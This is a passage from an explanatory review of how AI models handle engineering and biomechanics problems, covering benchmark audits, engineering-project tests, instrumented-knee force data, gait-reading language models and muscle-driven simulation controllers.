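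In four of the tests, reviewers examined 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They attributed 95% of the failures to the benchmark (143) or the grader (95), and the other 12 to the model. Across all six tests the share was 94% (289 of 308 errors), although data on grader errors was not available for two of the tests. The table gives the model's average accuracy before and after the corrections. The first three tests use questions from existing exercises and exams, while experts wrote new questions for the other three.

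| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The way the researchers chose questions for review probably raised some of the corrected scores. In the first four tests, reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed and removed those with a defect. The effect can be large. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model failed 98 of 202 questions in the run used for the audit, and the reviewers removed 86 of those 98. The model had already passed 104 of the 116 questions that remained, so the removals raised its pass rate from 51% to 90% with no new correct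 answers.

Removing a question that has no valid answer is reasonable. Ansari and colleagues add that the model often had the right answer when the key was wrong, so the removed questions were not all ones it couldn't do. But nobody checked the 104 questions it passed for defects, and some of its correct marks may have come from luck or a faulty key. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56, including 19 where one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled these disagreements. The reviewers could also see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, and either might have influenced them.

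CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt, which covers research-level physics, provide better evidence. For these benchmarks, the physicists reviewed every question in their sample, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired most of the defective ones. They kept 49 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 54 of the 56 they reviewed in CritPt. Adding a missing assumption might make a question easier, but the CritPt repairs had only a small effect. When Ansari and colleagues used their own answers and grading, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 original questions and 87.5% after the repairs. They had no access to the official answers, so they couldn't determine exactly why the published score was only 32.3%.

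On the questions it still missed after correction, the model sometimes calculated everything it needed but reported a different quantity from the one requested, or overlooked a special case that the question allowed. It also applied valid results where their conditions didn't hold. In a problem about an exploding projectile, all four attempts treated the fragments' landing points as if they described the system at one moment, even though the fragments could land at different times. Using one equation for an elbow with two active muscles would be a similar mistake. Projectile motion is among the best-documented subjects in physics, so a model can make this kind of error even on a common subject.

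### From exercises to whole projects

Two 2025 studies tested work that falls between an exercise and a project. In *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), models wrote 33 short programs for structural calculations, based on material for a first graduate course. Most of the tasks use matrix structural analysis, a method for frames built from beams and bars. The rest use the related finite element method, which divides a body into many small pieces to calculate how it deforms. In December 2025, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, completed 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 26 in all five. It evidently had the knowledge needed for the four tasks it completed in only some attempts, but it was unreliable on them.

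*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions. Human solutions averaged 8.74 points, while the best models scored about 7. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap is not a good guide to current models. The benchmark's method of rewriting questions is more useful because it can help separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning.

More recently, *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 85 whole projects in civil, electrical, mechanical and structural engineering. For each project, the model receives a brief and an average of 61 files, such as drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated versions of documents. It must produce the files that an engineer would deliver to a client. One project requires a 3D model of the cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers above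 128 equipment cabinets. If any of these collides with a solid object, the design scores 0%.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 50.6%, followed by GPT-6-Astra with 48.3%. Opus 5.5's average varied only from 47.3% to 50.6% across seven harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and files. In the best harness, it scored 69.9% on civil projects, 50.7% on electrical, 46.6% on structural and 40.5% on mechanical. The mechanical projects include choosing cooling towers, pumps and pipes, so they are only weak evidence about joint forces. Han and colleagues give no score for human engineers, so it is hard to judge how far these results fall short of professional work.

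### Why 91% of the requirements is not enough

Practising engineers wrote 44 of the projects from start to finish. The score for each of these is the weighted share of yes-or-no criteria that the work meets, with about 21 criteria per project. Most of the other 41 projects use a stricter formula:

s = 0.4p + 0.6 · G · O′

Here p is the fraction of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (those on safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the design's quality, such as how cheap it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

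For a project that asks for the cheapest acceptable design, the grader first calculates O, which is a proven lower limit on the cost divided by the actual cost. It then compares O with the value for a simple design that meets the constraints but makes no attempt to save money:

O′ = (O − O_simple) / (1 − O_simple)

with any negative result counted as 0. Suppose no acceptable design can cost less than $80,000, the simple design costs $160,000 and the model's design costs $100,000. Then O_simple is 0.5, O is 0.8 and O′ is 0.6. If the model's design meets all 30 of its constraints, it scores

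0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

If one cable is too thin and violates a hard constraint, the design loses all credit for cost and scores 0.4 × 29/30, or about 0.39, so a single mistake removes nearly half of the score. The simple design would get 0.40 even though it meets every constraint, so a score well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean a design is unsafe.

On the projects in this second group, the parts of Opus 5.5's designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the parts met every hard constraint. These figures are compatible because a part fails if it violates any one of its hard constraints. If a part had nine independent checks and passed each one 91% of the time, it would pass all nine with a probability of

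0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43

The number nine is only an illustration. The projects average about 30 constraints, some of which are not hard, and failures tend not to be independent. If all 30 were hard and independent, a 91% pass rate on each would leave only 6% of designs acceptable.

To pass all nine checks 90% of the time, a model would need to pass each check 98.8% of the time. A model can therefore meet most requirements and still produce mostly unacceptable designs, much as small errors add up over the five steps of a joint force calculation. An engineer would be right to reject a design with one dangerous fault. But we can't tell from the low share of acceptable designs whether the faults occurred on subjects that were rare in the training data.

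### What else could explain the low project scores

Han and colleagues built many of the projects in a way that made low scores more likely. For the 41 projects with mostly formula-based scores, engineers wrote the initial briefs and an AI agent developed the files and grading programs. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5, then tried to solve each project, typically three times. If its average score was too high, the first agent made the project harder and the process started again. Engineers later made some projects harder still. The resulting projects are hard for Opus 5 by design, and probably also for its successor, Opus 5.5.

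This selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 44 projects written by engineers weren't selected this way, yet Opus 5.5 scored only 53.1% on them, compared with 48.0% on the other 41. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the grading differs, but the small gap suggests that projects can be hard without being selected against a particular model.

Missing knowledge is also a less likely explanation for failures on projects than on closed-book questions, because the project files contain many of the rules and values that the model needs. The model still has to find the right document, notice which version is current and apply the requirements consistently, and it can fail at any of these even if the engineering is familiar. A project's score varied by about 15 percentage points on average across three runs of Opus 5.5 in the same harness. Some of this variation probably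 reflects unreliable execution, since a model that lacked a necessary fact would be more likely to fail in the same way each time.

It is unclear whether differences in documentation explain the 29-point gap between civil and mechanical projects. Han and colleagues didn't count how much training text each field has, and the tasks in the two fields differ in many other ways. Some require a memo about an existing plan, while others require a complete new design at minimum cost. The results show that current models are unreliable at this kind of work, but researchers would need a different test to measure the effect of rarity.

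### A matched test for rarity

Such a test would use pairs of problems that are equally difficult but differ in how well documented they are. The easiest way to make the difficulty equal is to use the same mathematics in two settings. The two-muscle elbow has a close counterpart in ordinary structural engineering. Consider a rigid lever that turns on a hinge, with two elastic wires holding it in place. Wire i has stiffness kᵢ and pulls at a distance rᵢ from the hinge. If the lever turns through a small angle θ, the wire stretches by rᵢθ and pulls with a force of kᵢrᵢθ. The moments of the wires must add up to the applied moment M, so

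Fᵢ = M rᵢkᵢ / Σ rⱼ²kⱼ

This is the earlier formula for dividing a load between muscles by the rule of least squared stress, with kᵢ in place of the squared muscle area Aᵢ². If the wires are the same distances from the hinge as the two elbow muscles (0.04 m and 0.02 m), and their stiffnesses are in the ratio 5.1² to 5.4², a moment of 19.37 N·m gives forces of 378 N and 212 N, the same as in the elbow.

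The lever with two wires is a standard exercise. A test could pair it with a rare problem that applies the same equation to two muscles that cross a wrist after surgeons have removed some of its bones. Both questions would have the same number of steps and the same numerical answers, so if a model solved only the first, neither the mathematics nor the length could explain the difference.

Each question should also come in two versions, one that supplies all the facts and rules and one that leaves out a fact the model must recall, such as the stiffness of steel for the lever or a published moment arm for the wrist. The omitted fact must have one accepted value. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method in EngiBench, where one version of a question adds the necessary formulas and constants and another reduces it to pure mathematics. On their multi-step questions, the extra knowledge raised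 accuracy by 16.6 percentage points for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.4 points for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The following invented results illustrate how to interpret the four versions:

| Setting | Facts supplied | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lever with two wires | 95% | 90% |
| Wrist after surgery | 90% | 50% |

With the facts supplied, the model scores 5 percentage points lower in the unfamiliar setting than in the familiar one. With the facts left out, the gap is 40 points, so 35 of those points come from the greater difficulty of recalling the rare facts. A search tool might remove most of those 35 points if the facts exist in print. If the gap stayed large even with the facts supplied, the model would also need to get better at recognising familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar setting.

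Researchers would have to measure rarity instead of guessing it from the subject. For a model with public training data, they could count documents that discuss the setting and the method together, because separate counts can be misleading, as in the earlier study of trivia questions. They could control rarity more cleanly by inventing an operation or device, writing documents about it, and training several copies of a model with none, ten or a thousand of those documents. Every copy would then get the same question, so its rarity would vary while its difficulty stayed the same. This would be expensive for large models, but researchers could try it on smaller ones first.

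Pairs of problems that don't share exactly the same equations need another measure of difficulty. Yang and Wang selected their first set with a score that doesn't depend on any model's answers. The score reflects how badly common shortcuts fail, how many kinds of behaviour the problem involves, and how sensitive the answer is to the input data. For instance, if one muscle holds the forearm, a 1% error in its moment arm changes the muscle force by about 1%. A problem in which the same error changed the answer by 20% would be harder to solve accurately, even if it were just as well documented. Engineers from unrelated fields could also attempt both problems with a sheet of the relevant formulas, to check that one isn't harder to understand.

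Researchers should choose the pairs of questions before any model attempts them, and have two independent programs check every answer. Reviewers should look for defects in all the questions, including those that models answer correctly. If one question in a pair is faulty, they should remove both, because removing only the rare questions that models failed would hide the effect the test is meant to measure. The answer form should let a model report and correct a flaw in the problem.

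The test should also include calculations of different lengths. If the gap between common and rare settings is small for one step but large for five, rarity may slightly lower the reliability of each step, and these small losses add up. FEM-Bench is useful for studying this because some of its tasks come in two or three versions with different helper programs. Giving the model more of the intermediate steps shortens the task without changing its subject.

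A few dozen pairs would probably be too few to detect a gap between rare and common questions. Suppose a model fails only the rare question in 15% of pairs and only the common one in 5%, a difference of 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 155 pairs. The problems would also have to be hard enough for the strongest models to make some mistakes. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 mechanics problems, so its results on that set could not show a gap.

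This design works for thinly documented methods and new combinations, because researchers can calculate the right answers. It works less well where measurements are scarce. A model may solve the equations for the reconstructed wrist perfectly, using the moment arms and load-sharing rule given in the question, and still give forces that differ from those in the patient's wrist. Finding that error requires comparing the calculation with measurements from a living joint.

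## How learned models perform in biomechanics

Researchers can directly measure the force inside a living joint only if the patient has an artificial joint with sensors in it. Public datasets cover a few dozen such patients, most of them elderly. For everyone else, researchers can only compare calculations with each other, and two calculations can give nearly the same result even when both are wrong.

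### What an instrumented knee can check

*Knee Adduction Moment and Medial Contact Force* describes an implant for the top of the shin bone that contains six strain gauges, which measure how much the metal deforms under load. It transmits 100 readings a second, from which researchers calculate the total force and the moments on the joint. They can also work out how the load divides between the medial (inner) and lateral (outer) sides of the knee. If F is the force along the shin, M the moment that tilts the knee sideways, and l the distance between the two contact areas, then

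F_med + F_lat = F

(F_med − F_lat) · l/2 = M

and so F_med = F/2 + M/l. With a force of 1,800 N, a moment of 20 N·m and a distance of 0.05 m, the medial side carries 1,300 N and the lateral side 500 N. The two-muscle elbow had one equation for two unknown forces, but here the implant provides a second equation. The error in the medial force is below 3% when the total exceeds 1,000 N. The forces in individual muscles remain unknown.

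Few people have such implants. *Loading of the hip and knee joints during whole body vibration training* reported in 2018 that its research group had published measurements, many of them in the online database OrthoLoad, from 17 hip patients and nine knee patients. The CAMS-Knee dataset has six patients with an average age of 68, according to *The Capacity of Generic Musculoskeletal Simulations to Predict Knee Joint Loading*. *In Vitro Verification of Simulated Daily Activities Using Implant-Specific Kinematics* still calls it the most comprehensive combined record of knee forces and knee motion available. The implant readings can't check a calculation for a sprinter or a jumper because, as *Review of Modelling Techniques for In Vivo Muscle Force Estimation* points out, researchers had used the implants only in elderly people doing everyday things such as walking and climbing stairs.

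The Grand Challenge Competition to Predict In Vivo Knee Loads used data of this kind to test musculoskeletal models. Competitors received medical scans and recordings of a patient's movements, ground forces and muscle activity, and had to predict the medial and lateral forces that the implant had measured. According to *EMG-Informed Neuromusculoskeletal Simulations Increase the Accuracy of the Estimation of Knee Joint*, the competition ran six times but with only four patients, one woman and three men, because the first two editions used people who also took part in later ones. The man in the fifth edition was 86, according to *How sensitive are predicted muscle and knee contact forces to normalization factors*, and the man in the sixth was 83, according to *On the consequences of intra-operative release versus over-tensioning*. Even for these unusually well-studied patients the data have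 gaps, and the electrical recordings from the vastus medialis, a large thigh muscle, were usable in only one of the four.

Calculated knee forces vary far more than measured ones. *Standardized Loads Acting in Knee Implants* reports that most calculations for level walking gave 200% to 400% of body weight, but others reached 450% and 670%. Measurements from instrumented knees ranged from 180% to 280%.

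*Using Musculoskeletal Models to Estimate in vivo Total Knee Replacement Kinematics* compared three physics-based models with readings from an implant. The implant recorded two force peaks per step, of about 2.2 and 1.9 times body weight. The models estimated the first peak at 1 to 2.3 times body weight and the second at 2.4 to 2.9, so all three overestimated the second by at least a quarter. Their typical error over the whole step was 0.38 to 0.62 times body weight, or roughly 280 to 460 N for a 75 kg person. They also tended to slightly overestimate the force on the medial side and underestimate it on the lateral side, and these errors partly cancel in the total.

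### Right motion, wrong forces

Because of muscle redundancy, a model can reproduce a recorded movement and still get the internal forces wrong. In the earlier elbow example, a tense triceps raised the joint force without moving the arm.

Uhlrich and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a simulation without muscles to design a gait that would reduce the load on the medial side of the knee. In the simulation, the gait lowered the knee adduction moment, a common stand-in for that load. When researchers later tested the gait experimentally, the muscles pulled harder, which offset part of the expected reduction in contact force.

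Even the forces between the feet and the ground can be wrong in a simulation that matches the motion well. Suppose a simulated foot pushes down too hard, by 20% of body weight, for 0.02 seconds. The body's upward acceleration is then off by about 2 m/s², which moves the body by

½ × 2 × 0.02² = 0.0004 m

or 0.4 mm. Hardly any motion-capture system would notice, and an equal error in the other direction a moment later would remove the leftover speed. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, cite an experiment in which two controllers tracked a movement about equally well. The one that had learned only to copy the motion made much larger errors in ground forces and joint moments than the one that had also learned from force data.

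### Networks that estimate knee forces

Specialised neural networks can replace the five-step calculation with a single prediction of joint force from recorded data. They could also make force estimates possible outside the laboratory, where force plates are impractical. For example, *Predicting Knee Joint Contact Force Peaks During Gait Using a Video Camera* (Lavikainen, Stenroth and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary video and wearable sensors.

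These networks learn from known forces, and researchers have to choose between a few measured forces and many calculated ones. *Machine Learning-Based Estimation of Knee Joint Mechanics from Kinematic and Neuromuscular Inputs* (Derungs, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) used implant readings from the CAMS-Knee dataset to train two kinds of network to predict medial and lateral forces during everyday activities. Each network was tested on a patient left out of training. This is a fair test on a new person, but the dataset has six patients, so a network can learn from at most five. The patient left out is also much like the others, because all are older patients with knee replacements who did the same activities in the same study.

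*On the prediction of tibiofemoral contact forces for healthy individuals*, published in January 2024, tested networks on new people with and without osteoarthritis. It reports accurate predictions for both groups, although the networks predicted the first force peak well only when their inputs included both forces and motion. The training data also contained both groups, so the result shows that the networks can handle new people but doesn't show whether they can handle a new kind of patient. Healthy people don't have instrumented knees, so their reference forces must have been calculated. A network that copied the three models above perfectly would have a test error of zero but would still overestimate the second peak by at least a quarter. *Smooth and accurate predictions of joint contact force time-series in gait* justifies using calculated forces on the grounds that direct measurement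 requires surgery and can't readily be extended to healthy volunteers.

Motion data are easier to collect than joint-force data, but they are still scarce by the standards of machine learning. Uhlrich and colleagues compare the 11,000 movements in AMASS, then the largest public collection of human motion, with the 3.2 million images in ImageNet, the photograph collection that helped start the boom in deep learning.

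### Gait data written as text

General language models can also read motion data if the numbers are written as text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Gait Classification Using Text-Encoded Kinematic Waveforms* (Dindorf, Dully and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of 20 healthy young adults who walked normally and then imitated six unusual gaits, such as a stiff-legged walk and a crouched one. Each example gave 13 joint and pelvis angles at 11 moments of the step cycle, or 143 numbers in total. The models received a description of each gait and had to name the one in the example.

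The study measures accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.59, or 0.70 when the prompt also gave the normal range for each angle. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a decades-old method that finds the most similar labelled examples, scored 0.88.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had labelled examples of all seven gaits from the other 19 people, while the language models had none. A fairer comparison is with a method that learned from examples of normal walking and flagged everything else. On the simpler task of deciding whether a gait was normal, that method scored 0.60 and GPT-5 scored 0.68.

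GPT-5's most common error was to mistake a bouncy walk for a crouched one. The knees bend deeply in both gaits, but in the bouncy walk they straighten again in each step. GPT-5's explanations stressed the deep bend and left out the straightening, although it was present in the numbers, which the nearest-neighbour classifier also used. The problem seems to be more a difficulty in reading a curve from a list of numbers than a lack of knowledge about gait. In the study, the models couldn't plot the curves or write code to analyse them, and GPT-5 dates from 2025.

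### BiomechGPT and people it has not seen

In *BiomechGPT*, Yang, Kennedy and Cotton (2025) trained a language model directly on motion. They filmed 467 people, many of whom used an artificial leg or had a neurological injury, and converted the video into joint angles. A separate network converted short stretches of motion into tokens from a set of 512. They added these tokens to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and trained the model on about 27,000 questions and answers about the recordings.

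About a tenth of the participants were kept out of training, so the results show how performance changes on unseen people. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 when every answer is correct. The simple method, XGBoost, used only the frequency of each motion token.

| Question | People in training | Unseen people | Simple method, unseen people | Chance |
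|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Is the movement impaired? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Which diagnosis? | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Which walking aid? | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Any history of falls? | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The model recognised activities equally well in both groups, probably because walking or standing up looks much the same in most people. Its accuracy dropped most for walking aids, which people use in different ways. The researchers had also removed the wrist and forearm angles, which would have helped it detect a cane. The odd result for falls comes from a test group of only two people.

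The model generally made more mistakes on spinal cord and brain injuries, which had fewer examples in the data than strokes and amputations. We would expect this if rarity matters, but the test included only 20 people, and the errors changed from one training run to the next.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that training on a wider range of questions improved the answers to the original ones, but their evidence is weak. They cite a rise in the diagnosis score from 0.68 to 0.73, but the first score is from a model with 1 billion parameters and the second is from a model with 4 billion. The smaller model scored 0.68 with or without the extra questions. The extra questions raised its score for detecting impaired movement from 0.84 to 0.88, but scores varied by about that much between training runs. BiomechGPT often made things up when asked questions outside those it had trained on.

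None of these questions has a force as its answer. BiomechGPT can estimate walking speed quite well in people it was not trained on (a correlation of 0.91 with measurements from an instrumented walkway), but its training data contain no joint forces from which it could learn to predict them.

### An agent that writes the analysis code

*BiomechAgent* (Cotton and Leonard, 2026) describes a system that writes and runs Python programs to analyse motion data instead of answering directly. Cotton and Leonard tested it on 310 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. It answered 43 of 44 questions about the contents of the database correctly and drew 48 of 50 graphs as requested.

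It did very badly at timing steps until the researchers gave it GaitTransformer, a neural network they had trained to detect when each foot touches and leaves the ground.

| Question | Agent alone | With GaitTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of footfalls | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Duration of strides and their phases | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Timing of foot contacts | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Walking speed and step length | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
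| Difference between left and right | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Detecting foot contact from joint angles alone usually takes many hand-tuned rules, and the agent had to come up with new ones for each question. With GaitTransformer, it answered 32 of 50 questions correctly, up from 5. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the test, because the agent's definition of step length didn't always match the one used for the instrumented walkway.

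The clinical results were uneven. In 7 of 8 cases, the agent correctly identified which of two people used an artificial leg. It identified the side affected by a stroke in only 2 of 9 cases, though random guessing would do that badly about 9% of the time. When comparing two people's balance, it was right in 9 of 20 cases, no better than chance.

The agent sometimes succeeded only when the question included a hint. Asked to find the recording in which a person stepped over a hurdle, it looked for a file labelled "hurdle", found none and stopped. When the question included the fact that stepping over a hurdle takes more hip bend than normal walking, the agent calculated the largest hip angle in every recording and found the right one. The model's training data very likely already contained this fact, so the agent probably failed at first because of its approach. Cotton and Leonard acknowledge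 that with detailed hints, the person asking may be supplying the intelligence instead of the model.

### Muscle-driven bodies and changed conditions

A third group of studies trains networks to move a simulated body by controlling its muscles. Most use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a physics simulator and receives a reward when they work. The simulator can supply unlimited practice, so a lack of motion data matters less here.

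*MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 69 teams trained controllers for two sports. In table tennis, the controller used 273 muscles of the trunk and right arm to return a ball. In football, it used 290 muscles of the trunk and legs to take a penalty. Conditions were fixed in the first phase and varied in the second.

The winning table-tennis team fell from 100% to 64% successful returns between the first and second phases, and another team fell from 96% to 1%. The only team to score in the football final, which used a slow approach and a small kick, fell from 100% to 32%. Many of the controllers had evidently learned a solution for one setting. But the second phase was harder, and teams could prepare for it, so the drop doesn't measure generalisation alone. All three leading table-tennis teams built a physical model of the ball's flight into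 their systems. Standard reinforcement learning without such a model returned at most 2% of balls, even in the first phase.

In *MyoAcross*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, in which different bodies performed the same movements. They built 416-muscle models of 141 real people, trained a controller on 110 of them and tested it on the other 31. A controller trained only on a generic body completed 8.3% of the walking movements, while one trained on the 110 bodies completed 89.2%. Adding ten artificial variants of each training body raised completion to 99.2%.

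The researchers then shortened one leg of each test body by up to 10%. Two controllers had trained on the same number of bodies, but one controller's training set included larger differences between left and right.

| Test body | Ordinary variants | Wider variants |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Left leg 10% shorter | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| Right leg 10% shorter | 20.6% | 87.9% |

As in the sphere experiment, the range of the training cases mattered even when their number stayed the same. But widening the range raised the average position error on unchanged bodies from 54 to 71 mm. The test covers only changes of shape and mass. The researchers scaled each muscle's strength from its length, and the model includes neither stretchy tendons nor diseased joints.

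Good control of the body also depended on accurate target motion. Shifting the target joint angles by 5° reduced completion to 70%, and shifting them by 10° reduced it to 24%.

### Checking the muscles as well as the movement

Electrical recordings from muscles show when each muscle is active, which can reveal some errors that are not visible in the motion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared their simulations with recordings from 120 men. The correlation between simulated and recorded muscle activity was 0.32 with the generic body and 0.41 with individual ones, where 1 would mean curves of the same shape. The error in the ground force fell from 0.149 to 0.139 body weights. Individual bodies improved the results for almost everyone in the group, but the simulated muscle activity still only loosely resembled the recordings, even though the controller completed every movement.

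*Beyond Kinematics* (Ahmad, Borden and Tucker, 2026) compared two simulation systems on a 140-second recording of one person walking. HyFyDy models muscles and tendons in detail, while MuJoCo uses simpler muscles with rigid tendons and runs faster. The best HyFyDy model had a muscle correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.11 for the MuJoCo model. The MuJoCo model walked without using three muscles that people need for walking, two in the buttocks and one in the thigh.

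Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the more realistic muscles explain the difference, but the two systems also used different learning methods and different numbers of muscles, and only the HyFyDy system penalised wasted effort. When the researchers added such a penalty to the MuJoCo system, the body couldn't take a step. The motion wasn't especially accurate in either system, with typical joint-angle errors of about 12° for HyFyDy and 15° for MuJoCo.

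Adapting the HyFyDy model to the person's own proportions lowered the muscle correlation from 0.40 to 0.20. Ahmad and colleagues changed the skeleton but not the muscles' properties, which may explain why this seems to contradict the MyoAcross result. A body with personalized bones and generic muscles may be less consistent than a fully generic one. The drop could also be due to chance, since there was only one participant.

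MSK-Bench has the widest range of movements, with 22 tasks for a body with 416 muscles. One of its controllers, trained to imitate recorded human movement, walked and ran well but failed every attempt at the stairs, even without any disturbance. Ou and colleagues then trained a second network to correct the controller's actions, and changed the rewards and the pace of the target motion. Success on the stairs rose from 0% to 100%, but the correlation with human muscle activity rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. In running, success rose from 90% to 100% and the correlation from 0.43 to 0.77.

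These correlations overstate the agreement, because the researchers rescaled each curve and shifted it in time to get the best match. A muscle could pull with twice the right force at the wrong moment and still score 1. The improved runner hit the ground with a peak force of 6.1 times body weight, although the training penalised forces above 2.5 times. Real runners at ordinary speeds reach about two to three times body weight. A joint force calculated from that simulation would be far too high, despite perfect success and a good muscle correlation.

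### Which failures come from rarity

What fixes a model's failure often tells us more about the cause than the subject of the question does. If training on broader data fixes it, the original data probably covered too little, but if a hint in the question is enough, the model probably already had the knowledge.

| Failure | What helped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with one short leg | Training on more uneven bodies | New combination |
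| Timing footfalls from joint angles | A specialised network | Thin documentation |
| Telling less common diagnoses apart | Nothing tested | Thin measurement |
| Finding the hurdle step | A hint in the question | Poor choice of method |
| Confusing bouncy and crouched gaits | Nothing tested | Poor reading of numbers as text |
| Unrealistic muscle activity | Individual bodies, a little | Redundancy and thin measurement |

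The second row is the least certain. A stronger model might write a good footfall detector without help, which would mean the failure came more from the weakness of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than from a gap in what people have written. The failure on the stairs isn't in the table because Ou and colleagues changed several things at once and didn't establish its cause.

Unrealistic muscle activity is the hardest failure to correct. A network can't learn how real people divide load between muscles just by practicing more in a simulator, and few recordings of human muscle activity are available to train it. MSK-Bench has human muscle data for only three of its 22 tasks, covering at most 12 muscles per task. Even complete recordings would show muscle activity rather than force. Only an implant measures joint force directly, and none of the simulation studies above checked its results against implant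 measurements.

### The newest general models

No study seems to have directly tested the newest general models on quantitative biomechanics. The language-model studies above used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemma 3 and other models that were old by late 2026, and no study had a model estimate a joint contact force.

MSK-Bench includes a small experiment with GPT-6 Astra, which solved all 77 problems in Yang and Wang's mechanics tests. Ou and colleagues had it set the activation of 354 muscles directly, without any training for the task. The simulated body fell after 0.75 seconds of walking, 2.02 seconds of running and 0.80 seconds on the stairs. Each task was run only once. The model could give a new command only every 0.2 seconds, so the walking body had received four commands when it fell. Few control methods would keep a person upright at that rate. Ou and colleagues don't treat the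 result as evidence of a general limit of the model, and it is little evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra could calculate the force in a knee.

In a second experiment, GPT-6 Astra adjusted the rewards while another network learned to control the muscles. The resulting controller tracked the motion slightly better and used less muscle activity than one trained with fixed rewards, but it stayed up for 360 steps, compared with 417 for the fixed-reward controller.

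The knee-load competition would be a suitable task, since a model could write the simulation code and researchers could compare its predictions with the loads measured by the implant. But the measurements from all four patients have been public for years, so a recent model may have trained on them. A convincing test would need unpublished measurements from a new patient.

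## Attempts to close the gap with more data, simulation and tools

Widening the training data can close the gap if the added examples vary in the same way as the new problem and have correct answers. Developers can often meet both conditions for thinly documented methods and for new combinations of familiar parts, but they can't do so by adding text or simulations when the missing item is a moment arm or joint force that nobody has measured. Other remedies give the model physical laws, documents or a solver instead of changing the training data. Most of the evidence comes from fluid flow, structures and general language models, because few researchers have tried these remedies on joint forces.

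### More data from the field itself

The most direct remedy is to train on more examples from the rare field. In engineering, the model is often a surrogate, a neural network trained to reproduce the results of a slow simulation. Each training example requires running the full simulation, so an engineer may have only a few dozen.

*PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) compared 66 models on seven kinds of task, including predicting the stress in a jet-engine bracket, the airflow around a car and the strength of concrete. In most tasks, each model trained on 20, 50, 100 and then 200 examples. The best model changed with the amount of data in six of the seven kinds of task.

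Large networks often did badly with little data. Trained on 20 examples, a network with 12 million parameters predicted the same mass for every car wheel, whatever its shape, while a version with 0.8 million parameters could tell the wheels apart. With 200 examples, the best models predicted wheel mass with an R² of about 0.93, up from 0.60 with 20.

More data did not help with every quantity. On the shapes in which the bracket vibrates, every model did worse than guessing the average at all four training set sizes. This may be partly because a vibration shape has no fixed sign. Swinging left and then right is the same vibration as swinging right and then left, but the numbers describing them have opposite signs. A network trained on an arbitrary mixture of the two would tend to predict values close to zero.

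Broad training in another field did not make up for a lack of suitable examples. On a problem about fluid pressure in porous material, a network with 122 million parameters, trained first to judge distances in photographs, did worse at every training size than guessing the average. It ranked first at judging distances with 20 examples. A standard image network with 8 million parameters and no earlier training did reasonably well on all four groups of image-like problems. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training.

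PhysicsBench takes its test cases from the same collections as its training cases, so its results show what happens when data are scarce, but not when the problem changes. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) tested such a change with a surrogate that predicts the air drag of cars. On 15 versions of a sedan from a family missing from its training data, the surrogate had an average error of 14.9% and an R² of −18.4. R² was so low because all 15 sedans had similar drag. The typical error was more than four times the spread of the true values, so the surrogate was useless for choosing between the sedans.

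The researchers then simulated 150 versions of the sedan and adapted the surrogate with 120 of them. They used it to find a shape with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.2599. A full simulation gave 0.2541, so the prediction was 2.3% too high, and the drag was 7.4% lower than the original sedan's. A modest number of variants of the same sedan was enough here, but the researchers had a simulator that could produce them on demand.

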